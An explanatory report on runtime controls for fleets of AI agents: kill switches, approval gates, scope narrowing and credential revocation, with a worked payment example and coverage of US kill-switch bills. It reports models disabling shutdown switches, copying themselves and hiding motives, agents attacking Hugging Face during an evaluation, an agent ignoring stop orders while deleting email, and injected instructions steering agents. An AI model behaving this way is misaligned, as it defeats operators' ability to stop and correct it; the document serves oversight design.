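# Pausing, Narrowing and Revoking: Runtime Controls for Fleets of AI Agents

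## Agent fleets, delegated authority and the three controls

Runtime controls let an organisation hold back, limit or end what its AI agents do while they are running. The obvious way to control a single agent is to end its process, the running program. A group of agents is harder to control this way because an agent that hands a task to another usually hands over some access too, and that access can stay usable after the first agent's process has ended. Operators can also pause an agent before a sensitive action, narrow what it may do without ending it, or revoke the credentials that it and other agents rely on.

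### Agents, orchestrators and fleets

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and begins again. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or an email, and turns the results into new input. It can also hold the loop at an approval gate, where the run waits for a person's decision. Many copies of one design can run at once, and each running copy, or instance, has its own context and acts separately.

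An orchestrator is an agent that splits a goal into smaller tasks and hands them to other agents, called workers or sub-agents. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) lists the contents of a good handoff: the goal, the available resources, the constraints, the observations so far and any open questions. It also recommends giving workers only the capabilities their assignments require.

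An agent fleet is a set of agents that can hand work and access to one another, whether one operator runs them all or several operators cooperate. Fleets that companies build on purpose are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms in mid-2026 and found that most had several agents but had not connected them. Coding tools were the exception, because their orchestrators often start workers to handle subtasks in parallel. Research on controlling fleets is ahead of practice, and much of it consists of preprints from the second half of 2026 with small or constructed tests.

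### How one agent gives another access

To read a database or move money, an agent must present a credential showing that it has permission. The credential can be a password, a cryptographic key or a token. A token is a string of data that a server issues and other systems accept as proof of permission. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it allows, with any limits on them, such as "read supplier records" or "pay approved suppliers up to $5,000".

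A gateway is a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that allows or denies each call. It is meant to control effects, which are changes outside the agent that the agent cannot undo alone, such as a payment or a sent email. A gateway can only control the calls that reach it, so its protection depends on complete mediation, which means that every path to an effect passes through the gateway. Even a strict gateway cannot stop a payment that the agent makes through a separate, direct connection to the bank.

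An agent delegates when it gives another agent a task and the authority to carry it out. The parent agent can pass on a token with a smaller scope than its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tokens whose cryptography prevents any later holder from widening their scope. Alternatively, separate software called a custodian can keep the credential, check the grant and perform the matching operation, so that the agent never holds anything it could reuse. Letting several agents share one account is careless, and Reid and colleagues warn that an operator may then be unable to trace an action to an accountable person.

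Security engineers call the narrowing of authority at each handoff "attenuation". *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation editor's draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, states the underlying rule that a delegate may pass on all the authority it holds, but no more. The draft also argues against banning further delegation, because preventing agents from passing on a small part of their authority leads to shared credentials and more privilege than the task needs.

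### An example fleet

For example, a manufacturer might run three AI agents. The operations manager authorizes planning agent A to order spare parts and pay the deposits on them. The finance manager authorizes billing agent B to pay suppliers' invoices. Both agents need supplier names, prices and bank details, so both delegate to records agent C, which looks these up, prepares the payment and delegates it to payment agent D, which another company runs.

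Each manager is an authorization root, the person or system from which a line of delegated authority starts. Each grant from a parent agent to a child agent is a delegation edge, and the example has three of them: A to C, B to C, and C to D. The edges together make up the delegation graph. Authority reaches D along two lines:

- operations manager → A → C → D
- finance manager → B → C → D

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a preprint on revocation, studies two complications in separate small graphs: an agent with two parents, and a chain that runs into another organisation. The example fleet has both. If the operations manager withdraws A's authority, C may still be authorised to work for B, provided that either grant is enough on its own. The manufacturer cannot end D's process itself, because D runs on another company's computers. That company, in turn, has to work out which person's authority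 C is using when it requests a payment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes the intended path as a human grant, then a scoped credential, then a chain that the receiving service can verify. It places only two papers in that category.

### Pausing, narrowing and revoking

Suppose someone in operations notices a deposit request for a supplier whose bank details changed overnight. Agent A may have acted on a forged email.

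**Pausing** delays an action without changing the agent's authority to take it. The manufacturer can require approval for payments, so that C's request waits for a decision before it goes to D, or it can suspend C entirely. The software in *AgentEvolver* (2026) preserves a suspended process but stops it from making progress, and it has separate states for a process that is idle, waiting for work, and for one that has exited. While C waits, A and B keep working and all four agents keep valid credentials, but outside conditions can change. For example, a supplier's quote may lapse. To undo a pause, the operator approves the action or resumes the process, which continues from where it stopped.

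**Narrowing** reduces an agent's effective authority, the part of its granted scope that it may use at a given moment. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) bases its model on the distinction between granted scope and effective authority. If G is the scope an agent received and E(t) is what it may use at time t, then E(t) ⊆ G must always hold, so effective authority can shrink and grow but never exceed the grant. The manufacturer might let C keep reading supplier records but remove its ability to request payments. C keeps running, and all work within the smaller scope continues. The operator can easily undo the change by lifting the restriction, because the original grant stays the same.

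In this model, a bound applies to a path as well as to an agent. C has one bound for work from A and another for work from B, and the manufacturer can restrict the first without changing the second. A gateway that checks only C's credential cannot apply separate bounds, so it would let the forged deposit through because the token is valid and the action is permitted. Khan and Syed present a design with worked examples but leave its evaluation to later work, so their paper is more useful as a definition of narrowing than as evidence that narrowing works.

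**Revoking** withdraws the grant itself. Gateways should then refuse every action that depends on it, including actions by agents further down the delegation chain. Revocation does not end any process or reverse payments already made. C can keep computing and calling tools, though the gateway should deny calls that rely on the withdrawn grant, and C can still serve B under the finance manager's authority. Revoking is the hardest of the three controls to undo because the manager has to issue a new grant. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, make this a strict rule in their protocol. Each grant carries a generation number, a retired generation never becomes active again, and any later authority needs a separate grant under a new number.

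### What outlives a stopped process

Ending A's process does none of these three things. It stops one program from computing, and whatever that program has already set in motion elsewhere may continue. Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority, and their list is long. The main kinds look like this in the example fleet:

| What remains | In the example fleet | How it can still lead to an effect |
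|---|---|---|
| Queued job | C's queue accepted a deposit request before A stopped | C takes the request from the queue and acts on it |
| Scheduled trigger | A set a timer to reorder filters every Monday | The scheduler starts a new run, although A has gone |
| Webhook, an automatic call from another system | A supplier's system sends a notice when parts are ready | The notice starts the next step, such as the final payment |
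| Derived token | C holds a token that descends from A's | C's token may stay valid after A's has ended |
| Reservation | A supplier is holding parts in the manufacturer's name | Another agent turns the hold into a purchase |
| Operation at a provider | The company behind D has accepted a payment order | The payment completes without a further check |

An agent's work can continue even when several signs suggest it has stopped. Zhu and Wang construct a case that applies to this fleet with little change. Before shutdown, A's work puts a message in a durable queue and creates a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels A's task and receives a confirmation, revokes A's token, and sees that A's process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, so C can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down C would prevent this, but it would also cut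 off B, which has done nothing wrong. Only the systems that accepted the leftover work can provide proof that it has ended.

Sub-agents can also keep running unseen after the agent that launched them has ended. Reid and colleagues describe these as orphaned instances and trace the problem to gaps in how an organisation tracks its agents' identities and lifetimes. Sometimes authority outlasts a process by design. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture that separates an agent's lasting identity from any running instance, so that the agent can restart after a crash or move to another machine without losing its authority. Because ending an instance leaves the identity intact, the architecture lists revoking and terminating as separate operations.

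A credential can also outlive its purpose while every process works normally. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for cases where the task is finished but no one has notified the gateway, so it still accepts the token. They recommend end dates for grants as a practical limit on the damage, but hold that authority should end as soon as its justification does, even if the token has not expired.

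### From access control to interruptible agents

Researchers in access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, studied delegation and revocation long before language models could use tools. Zhu and Wang draw on this work, which classified the meanings a revocation can have and formally described delegation across distributed systems. The mechanisms in everyday use are simpler. A certificate revocation list names certificates that systems should no longer accept. OAuth, a widespread standard for granting one application access to another, lets a client ask the issuing server to invalidate a particular token. Liu and colleagues object that such mechanisms act on a credential, whereas the operator of a fleet may need to withdraw the authority one agent has granted another without changing the rest of the delegation graph.

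In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues called for AI agents to be interruptible. They regarded the ability to turn an agent off as crude but essential, and suggested that companies deploying agents could have a duty to let users start a graceful shutdown at any time. Users could stop the agent entirely or remove part of its authority by halting one category of actions, for example by revoking its access to financial credentials. The paper also covers pausing, through human approval for high-stakes actions and through agents that periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorizes them.

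"Graceful" matters because an interruption can leave work half done. In the white paper's example, a user shuts down an agent after it has sent two invitations for a five-person meeting. Shavit and colleagues propose that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script telling the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. They concede that the fallback for longer, more complex sequences of actions might itself require an agent.

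They discuss sub-agents only briefly, saying that the requirement should "likely" extend recursively so that the original user can gracefully terminate every sub-agent that an agent has spawned. They leave open how a deployer could ensure that agents start only sub-agents that can be terminated this way. Reid and colleagues took up the idea in August 2026 and called it recursive shutdown. An orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it on to its sub-agents. In case the signal fails, they add time limits on each agent's life and ceilings on the number of sub-agents. They recommend all these measures for systems in which a single organisation governs every agent. The example fleet is not such a system, since C answers to two managers and D belongs to another company, and it is unclear who the "original user" of either would be.

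People who build and study agents differ on which control an operator should rely on. Some would stop a misbehaving agent and everything it has started, because partial measures leave a suspect program running. Others would keep agents at work but have a person approve each sensitive action. A third group would narrow an agent's scope while it runs, ending the dangerous part of its work and letting the useful part continue. Still others would rely on credentials that soon expire automatically, so that authority lapses even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

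## The case for stopping an agent outright

A kill switch ends an agent's execution, whatever the agent is doing, and ideally keeps it from restarting. People who favour this control would use it first and investigate afterwards. In the example fleet, the operations manager would shut down planning agent A as soon as someone noticed the changed bank details, then read the suspicious email.

### The argument for a blunt control

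The main advantage of stopping an agent outright is that the operator needs to know very little. To narrow A's scope, the manager must work out which of its permissions an attacker could misuse. To approve payments one at a time, someone must tell forged requests from real ones, and A's explanation of a request is no help if an attacker has shaped it. To stop A, the operator needs only a suspicion and a way to find the process. Stopping is also easy to rehearse, since an operator can shut down a healthy agent at a quiet time and check that it stops.

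The speed of agents strengthens the case for stopping them outright. A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, which may be in an email or document it reads, and can send many requests in the time a person needs to assess one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, argues that existing defences still work against AI-enabled attacks but must cope with a much faster pace. With a kill switch, a person makes one decision instead of having to judge every request correctly at that pace, as an approval gate requires.

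Supporters also want it to be clear that people are in charge, and American campaigners want the law to guarantee an off switch. Several endorsed a kill switch bill in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In it, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says no company should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. He gives no data for this prediction. The release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but this measures only demand for a switch.

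### Telling a model to stop and ending its process

Unlike a kill switch, a "stop" message typed into an agent's chat window works only if the model obeys it. The message is added to the model's context, alongside the original task and everything the agent has read since. The harness may deliver it only after the current step has finished, and the model must then give it priority over the task. A model that misreads the message, or gives more weight to an attacker's instructions, can carry on with the task or follow the attacker.

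Ending the process stops the harness instead. Without a harness to turn its output into tool calls, that instance of the model cannot act, regardless of what it would have output. Operating systems have long combined the two methods. They first signal a program to exit, which gives it a chance to save its work, and force it to end if it does not. An operator could do the same with an agent, allowing a few seconds for the graceful shutdown that Shavit and colleagues describe before ending the process.

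A forced stop still depends on the agent being unable to disable the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that researchers have caught models copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. An agent that can edit its own harness, or that holds an administrator's password for the machine it runs on, could disable the switch too. One remedy is to put the control in a layer the agent has no permission to change. IT Brew mentions Nvidia's Sentry, a hardware-level product launched in September 2026 that is meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries.

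### The kill switch bills in Congress

Two American bills would require some AI companies to have such a switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated ten days earlier, covers a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

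- it operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

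Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk. Lieu's office describes the bill as also requiring the ability to throttle, or slow, a system, but the draft only requires the secretary to consider throttling when writing the rule. The secretary would also have to consider disabling a single capability and switching to a backup or an earlier version.

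These duties fall on the companies that supply models. The manufacturer in the example fleet would almost certainly be exempt, but its supplier could suspend the manufacturer's account. If A, B and C all relied on that account, they would lose access to their model at the same time, but their tokens would stay valid and payment agent D would keep running.

The secretary could also order a company to act after a "covered incident". These include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which investigators would then verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a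 day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The definition excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The bill's emergency powers might therefore not cover it. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends once an agent reaches another company's systems, particularly since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing".

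Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced the AI Emergency Button Act in September. Kennedy said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Developers would decide when to use it, while the House bill also lets the government order a shutdown. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as more delay.

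Neither bill had passed by mid-September. Lieu had called for a vote this year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the November elections. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) cites an Associated Press survey of Congress in which members of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which is more directly relevant to fleets, had not yet been formally introduced. According to WLRN, it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for guidelines on how organisations can find, track and control their agents.

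### What a commercial switch does

Companies can already buy products called kill switches. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, announced one in November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its software for monitoring agents inside an organisation. An authorised administrator triggers it, and the software records each action in an audit trail. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes the steps, which the last column below applies to the example fleet, with agent A as the target.

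| Step | Availability | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop A's execution at the gateway | Available now, according to CrowdStrike | A's process, and any call it makes by a route that bypasses the gateway |
| Stop A's execution on the endpoint, the computer where it runs | Planned for "soon" | Jobs that A has already placed in C's queue |
| Block A from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers | Available now, according to CrowdStrike | A copy of A on a computer outside the group |
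| Cut A's access to the company network | Available now, according to CrowdStrike | Payment agent D, which runs on another company's network |

Buyers should look closely at the first two rows. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports the company's claims that the product is available immediately and lets a defender terminate an agent where it runs. TechRadar reports that the version on sale stops agents at the gateway, and that endpoint stops will come later. A gateway stop can prevent much harm, but it leaves the agent's process running and depends on complete mediation, meaning that all of the agent's actions must pass through the gateway.

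Ending a process may not keep an agent stopped, because companies often set up software to restart automatically after a crash. The block on relaunching addresses this. None of the steps revokes a token that agent A has already passed to another agent.

Other vendors use the same name for different controls. According to TechRadar, Straiker lets customers suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security's version shuts down a single agent, and the company says it can reverse the shutdown. By the field's definitions, these products mix pausing, revoking and terminating, so buyers need to ask what happens to an agent's process, credentials and queued work after someone presses the button. The vendors' announcements include no independent tests.

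### How long a stop took in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a rare real failure with known dates. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, its agents carried out the attack from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It told the public the next day, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

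Nine days passed between the start of the attack and the start of containment, seven of them after the attack had ended. A faster switch would have saved little of that time, because OpenAI first had to learn that its agents were involved. OpenAI had made the model and was running the evaluation, so it was unusually well placed to find out. A company that rents a model from one supplier and connects it to another company's agents would have to gather the same information from several sources. This is a single incident in an unusual setting, but it suggests that detecting a problem can take much longer than stopping the agents.

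### Which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, made the same objection to CrowdStrike's product. He told Cybernews that stopping an agent is the easy part, and that it is harder to know which one to stop, to stop it in time and to prove afterwards what it did. Mitiga also sells security services, but the July dates support his point. In the example fleet, the bank sees only payment agent D. If D sends money to the wrong account, the manufacturer has to trace the request through C to either A or B before it can stop the source.

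Supporters of a switch can answer that operators should do this work before an emergency. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key to outside services. If a key starts running up charges in a loop, the operator knows which agent is responsible and can disable it. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, advises companies to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload an identity. These measures shorten the search but help less when A has passed a harmful request to C, because the request then arrives under C's identity.

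An operator who cannot find the source of the problem in time can stop the whole fleet. This is the only answer to Parnes's objection that requires no investigation, and it shows why supporters value a blunt control. But it also stops the healthy agents, which makes the other objections more serious.

### Lost work and services that depend on the agent

Stopping an agent throws away unfinished work and may interrupt people who rely on it. But JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, says in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* that a customer can stop the one system that has gone wrong while everything else keeps running. The company says this works because each agent has its own set of permissions.

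That precision does not help with a shared agent such as C. The manufacturer can shut down C without touching the other processes, but B may then keep running with nothing useful to do.

Shutting down a model does more damage when many companies share it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. In an opinion article, Lieu argues that the government improvised with a trade rule because it had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". He uses the episode to support his bill, which would set up a procedure in advance. The episode also illustrates a concern about business continuity that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises about the bill, because a business cannot prevent its supplier's model from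 going offline.

Operators can prepare for some of this. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, advises clients who are retiring an agent to review its last 60 days of activity, including its interactions with other agents, and to map who uses it and what would fail without it. He also recommends deactivating the agent but keeping its prompts, reference material and safety settings, so that staff can restore it quickly. In an emergency, though, no one has time for that review, so the map is useful only if someone has already made it and kept it current.

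A company that suspects an agent has been hijacked has good reason to stop it, despite the disruption. The company can usually redo an hour of lost work, but it may never recover money sent to a thief. The case for stopping is weaker when an agent is merely unreliable or when a hospital or power company depends on it. A gentler restriction may then prevent the harm with less disruption.

### Who owns the switch

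Stopping an agent shows who is in charge only if everyone involved agrees on who may order the stop. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should hold the switch when the AI is part of business software. The vendor can see problems across many customers, while the customer knows which services would fail if the agent stopped. A sensible contract would let either side stop the agent and would specify who may restart it. In the example fleet, C works for two managers. If either can stop C alone, operations can halt finance's payments, but requiring both to agree would give a thief more time.

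The House and Senate bills differ on the largest models, and critics distrust any central switch. Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, says no one has settled who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm. Marlin also warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract criminals, who could steal it, forge a shutdown order or hold the button for ransom.

Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no deadline for that decision. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. A false alarm could therefore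 keep a service offline for most of a week before any court considered it.

Marlin's warning about theft applies equally to a company's own switch. An attacker who controls the switch can shut down a business without hijacking any agents. An operator can reduce the risk by requiring strong proof of identity from whoever triggers a stop and by letting each administrator stop only part of the fleet. Both precautions make the switch slower or narrower, which removes some of its appeal.

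### When a stop should be automatic

CrowdStrike leaves the decision to stop an agent to a person. Trust3 AI, another vendor, offers a switch that can also trigger itself when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold, according to TechRadar. Trust3's approach is better for speed because the switch doesn't have to wait for an administrator.

Automatic stops need a signal, and the available signals are ambiguous. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular suggests watching for spikes in an agent's requests, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals of permission. A hijacked agent might produce all of these, but so might a healthy one that is closing the quarter's accounts or working with a misconfigured permission.

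Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when hijacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. In 10,000 runs with a single hijack, it would stop about 100 healthy runs along with the hijacked one, so roughly one stop in a hundred would be right.

That may still be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a flagged agent really is hijacked, h the harm it could do per minute, t the minutes a person needs to respond, and c the cost of stopping a healthy agent. An automatic stop is worth its cost when

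p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

If p is 1% and a mistaken stop costs $500 (c), an automatic stop is justified only when the harm during the delay would exceed $49,500. An agent that can make one irreversible $5,000 payment a minute could do that much harm if a person took ten minutes to respond, but not if the person took two. The operator can therefore justify waiting for a human by keeping someone on call or by lowering the payment limit. If the stop is easy to reverse, c falls, and less potential harm is needed to justify stopping the agent automatically.

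It makes sense to split the decision to stop an agent between software and a person. Software can suspend the agent at once when the signal is strong and the possible harm is irreversible, and a person can then decide whether to end the process or let it resume. If a sudden stop could injure someone, a person should also decide whether to suspend the agent. Restarting should require a person's approval too, because an agent that attempted a payment after reading a forged email may read the email and try again if it resumes automatically.

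## The case for pausing before sensitive actions

Most of an agent's work can do little harm. Planning agent A might compare filter prices all morning, and the danger comes only when it requests a payment. Supporters of approval gates would let routine work run and have a person decide before each sensitive action. The operations manager would then not need to shut A down over the forged email. The deposit request would wait for the manager, who would notice the new bank details and refuse it, while A's other orders went ahead.

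### Why people should decide late

A late decision is usually better informed. When the manager first lets A pay deposits, nobody knows which suppliers, sums and accounts will come up, but a request that reaches the gate includes all three. Waiting also does little harm in most cases, because the manager can approve a delayed payment an hour later. Refusing a request stops only that action, rather than ending the whole run as a kill switch would.

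The gate must be part of the harness, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, just as it can fail to follow a message to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

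### How an approval gate works

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK are two frameworks, or code libraries, for building agents. Their approval gates work in much the same way:

1. The developer decides which actions need approval. In the OpenAI SDK this is a setting on each tool, and OpenAI gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, from the company behind LangGraph, describes a list of tools with a rule for each. A rule can also check a call's arguments, so that payments to a familiar account run and payments to a new one wait.
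2. When the model proposes one of these actions, the framework suspends the run before the tool executes.
3. The framework saves the run's state so that it can continue later. For real deployments, LangChain recommends keeping the state in lasting storage such as a database.
4. The application shows the request to a person.
5. The person answers. LangChain's software accepts four answers: approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or reply in place of the tool.
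6. The framework loads the saved state and continues. After an approval, it runs the tool. After a rejection, it passes the refusal to the model, which carries on without that action. An operator who wants to cancel the whole run must do so separately.

Small coding errors can defeat the approval gate. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from its beginning, so a step that emails a supplier and then asks for approval may send the email twice. When a run resumes, LangChain's software also rechecks the rule that decides whether a tool needs approval. If the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs even though the reviewer rejected it. A rule that depends on something changeable, such as today's list of approved suppliers, could therefore allow a payment that the manager had refused. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, also found that parallel branches can act while one branch waits.

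Both the call to a sub-agent and the sub-agent's own tool calls can require approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that approval requests from nested agents appear on the outer run, so a person can respond to requests from an orchestrator and its workers in one place. The manufacturer could use this for agents it builds into a single application. Payment agent D runs separately at another company, so the manufacturer has to require approval before C sends its request.

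### Which actions need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying rules in a fixed order. The software first refuses anything that matches a deny rule, then runs anything that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore goes to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Operators should also ask whether an action reaches outside the organisation, because they cannot recall an email or correct another company's records.

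Applied to the example fleet, these tests might give the following rules:

| Action | Can the manufacturer undo it? | Possible cost | Reaches outsiders? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier's price | Nothing to undo | None | No | Run |
| Ask a known supplier for a quote | No | Low | Yes | Run |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | High | No | Ask a person |
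| Pay a $4,000 deposit | Rarely | High | Yes | Ask a person |
| Send all supplier records to an unknown address | No | High | Yes | Refuse |

Later payments depend on the bank details, but the risk of changing them is easy to overlook because editing an internal record seems harmless and reversible. If the manufacturer required approval only for payments, the approver would see a request to pay the account on file and have little reason to object.

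An agent could also get around a limit on each payment by splitting one large payment into ten small ones, so the gate should keep a running total for each supplier. Broad categories stop safe actions along with dangerous ones. Adding more categories makes the rules more precise but harder to maintain.

People who use agents at work make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and more guarded about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. A fixed list of tools is a poor way to control actions outside the task, because the same payment may be part of one assignment and unrelated to another.

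### What the approver needs to see

A request in a fleet may pass through several agents before it reaches a person. If the screen shows only "C requests a $4,000 payment to an approved supplier", the manager cannot tell that the request began with A reading an email. The manager needs to see the original wording of the assignment, the chain of delegation from the manager to A to C, and the exact amount and account. The date of the last change to the account would expose this fraud.

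Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in Claude Code, its coding agent. Inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that runs when a task is delegated, while the software can still compare the task with the user's request. A person who sees only C's side of the conversation has the same limitation as a check that runs only inside the sub-agent.

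The details in an approval request can be correct and still mislead if they describe only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but approving the request would break the user's rule.

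Their remedy is a screen that quotes the original restriction, shows the exact action and states its combined consequence, with links to the supporting events. A separate recorder supplies those events, so the screen does not depend on the agent's own account of its work. They tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 using each of four screens. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

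| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

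Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The gain from organising that information was smaller and uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new screen did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the new screen. Delegation produces long chains, so one summary sentence is unlikely to solve the problem.

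### When nobody answers or the facts change

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. A deposit request that arrives on Friday evening could still be waiting on Monday, after the supplier's quote has lapsed. The operator therefore needs to set a deadline and decide in advance what happens when it passes.

Refusal is the safer default for payments, because automatic approval would let them through when no one is there to review them. But refusal can also do harm, for example if the part is for a machine that keeps workers safe. For urgent requests, the gate can alert a second approver well before the deadline. Claude Code has a blunter rule for sessions with no person to ask. It ends the process if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

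Even when someone answers, the facts may have changed. LangChain advises developers to recheck outside information such as prices, stock and policy after a long wait, before the action takes effect. In the example fleet, the gate should also check that the manager's grant to A still stands. If the deposit has risen from $4,000 to $4,600, the old approval does not cover it, and the agent should submit a new request. A manager can avoid some repeat requests by approving a range, such as "up to $4,500 to this account before 5 p.m."

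### How many reviewers a fleet needs

The main objection to approval gates is that people cannot make so many decisions well. Suppose an operator runs 200 agents, each agent makes three requests an hour, and a person needs one minute for each request. The work comes to

200 × 3 × 1 = 600 minutes of review per hour

That is ten reviewers with no breaks or spare time, so they could never clear the backlog from a burst of requests. If they spent 80% of their time on requests, the operator would need 13 reviewers, or 39 to cover the whole day in three shifts.

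Faster decisions require fewer reviewers but bring back the problem of poor information. At 33 seconds per request, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their best screen, the same 600 requests need between five and six reviewers. At 16 seconds, the time for a short description, three reviewers are enough, but volunteers who saw only that description approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

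### How well people decide

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These high rates aren't proof of carelessness, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they want a better one.

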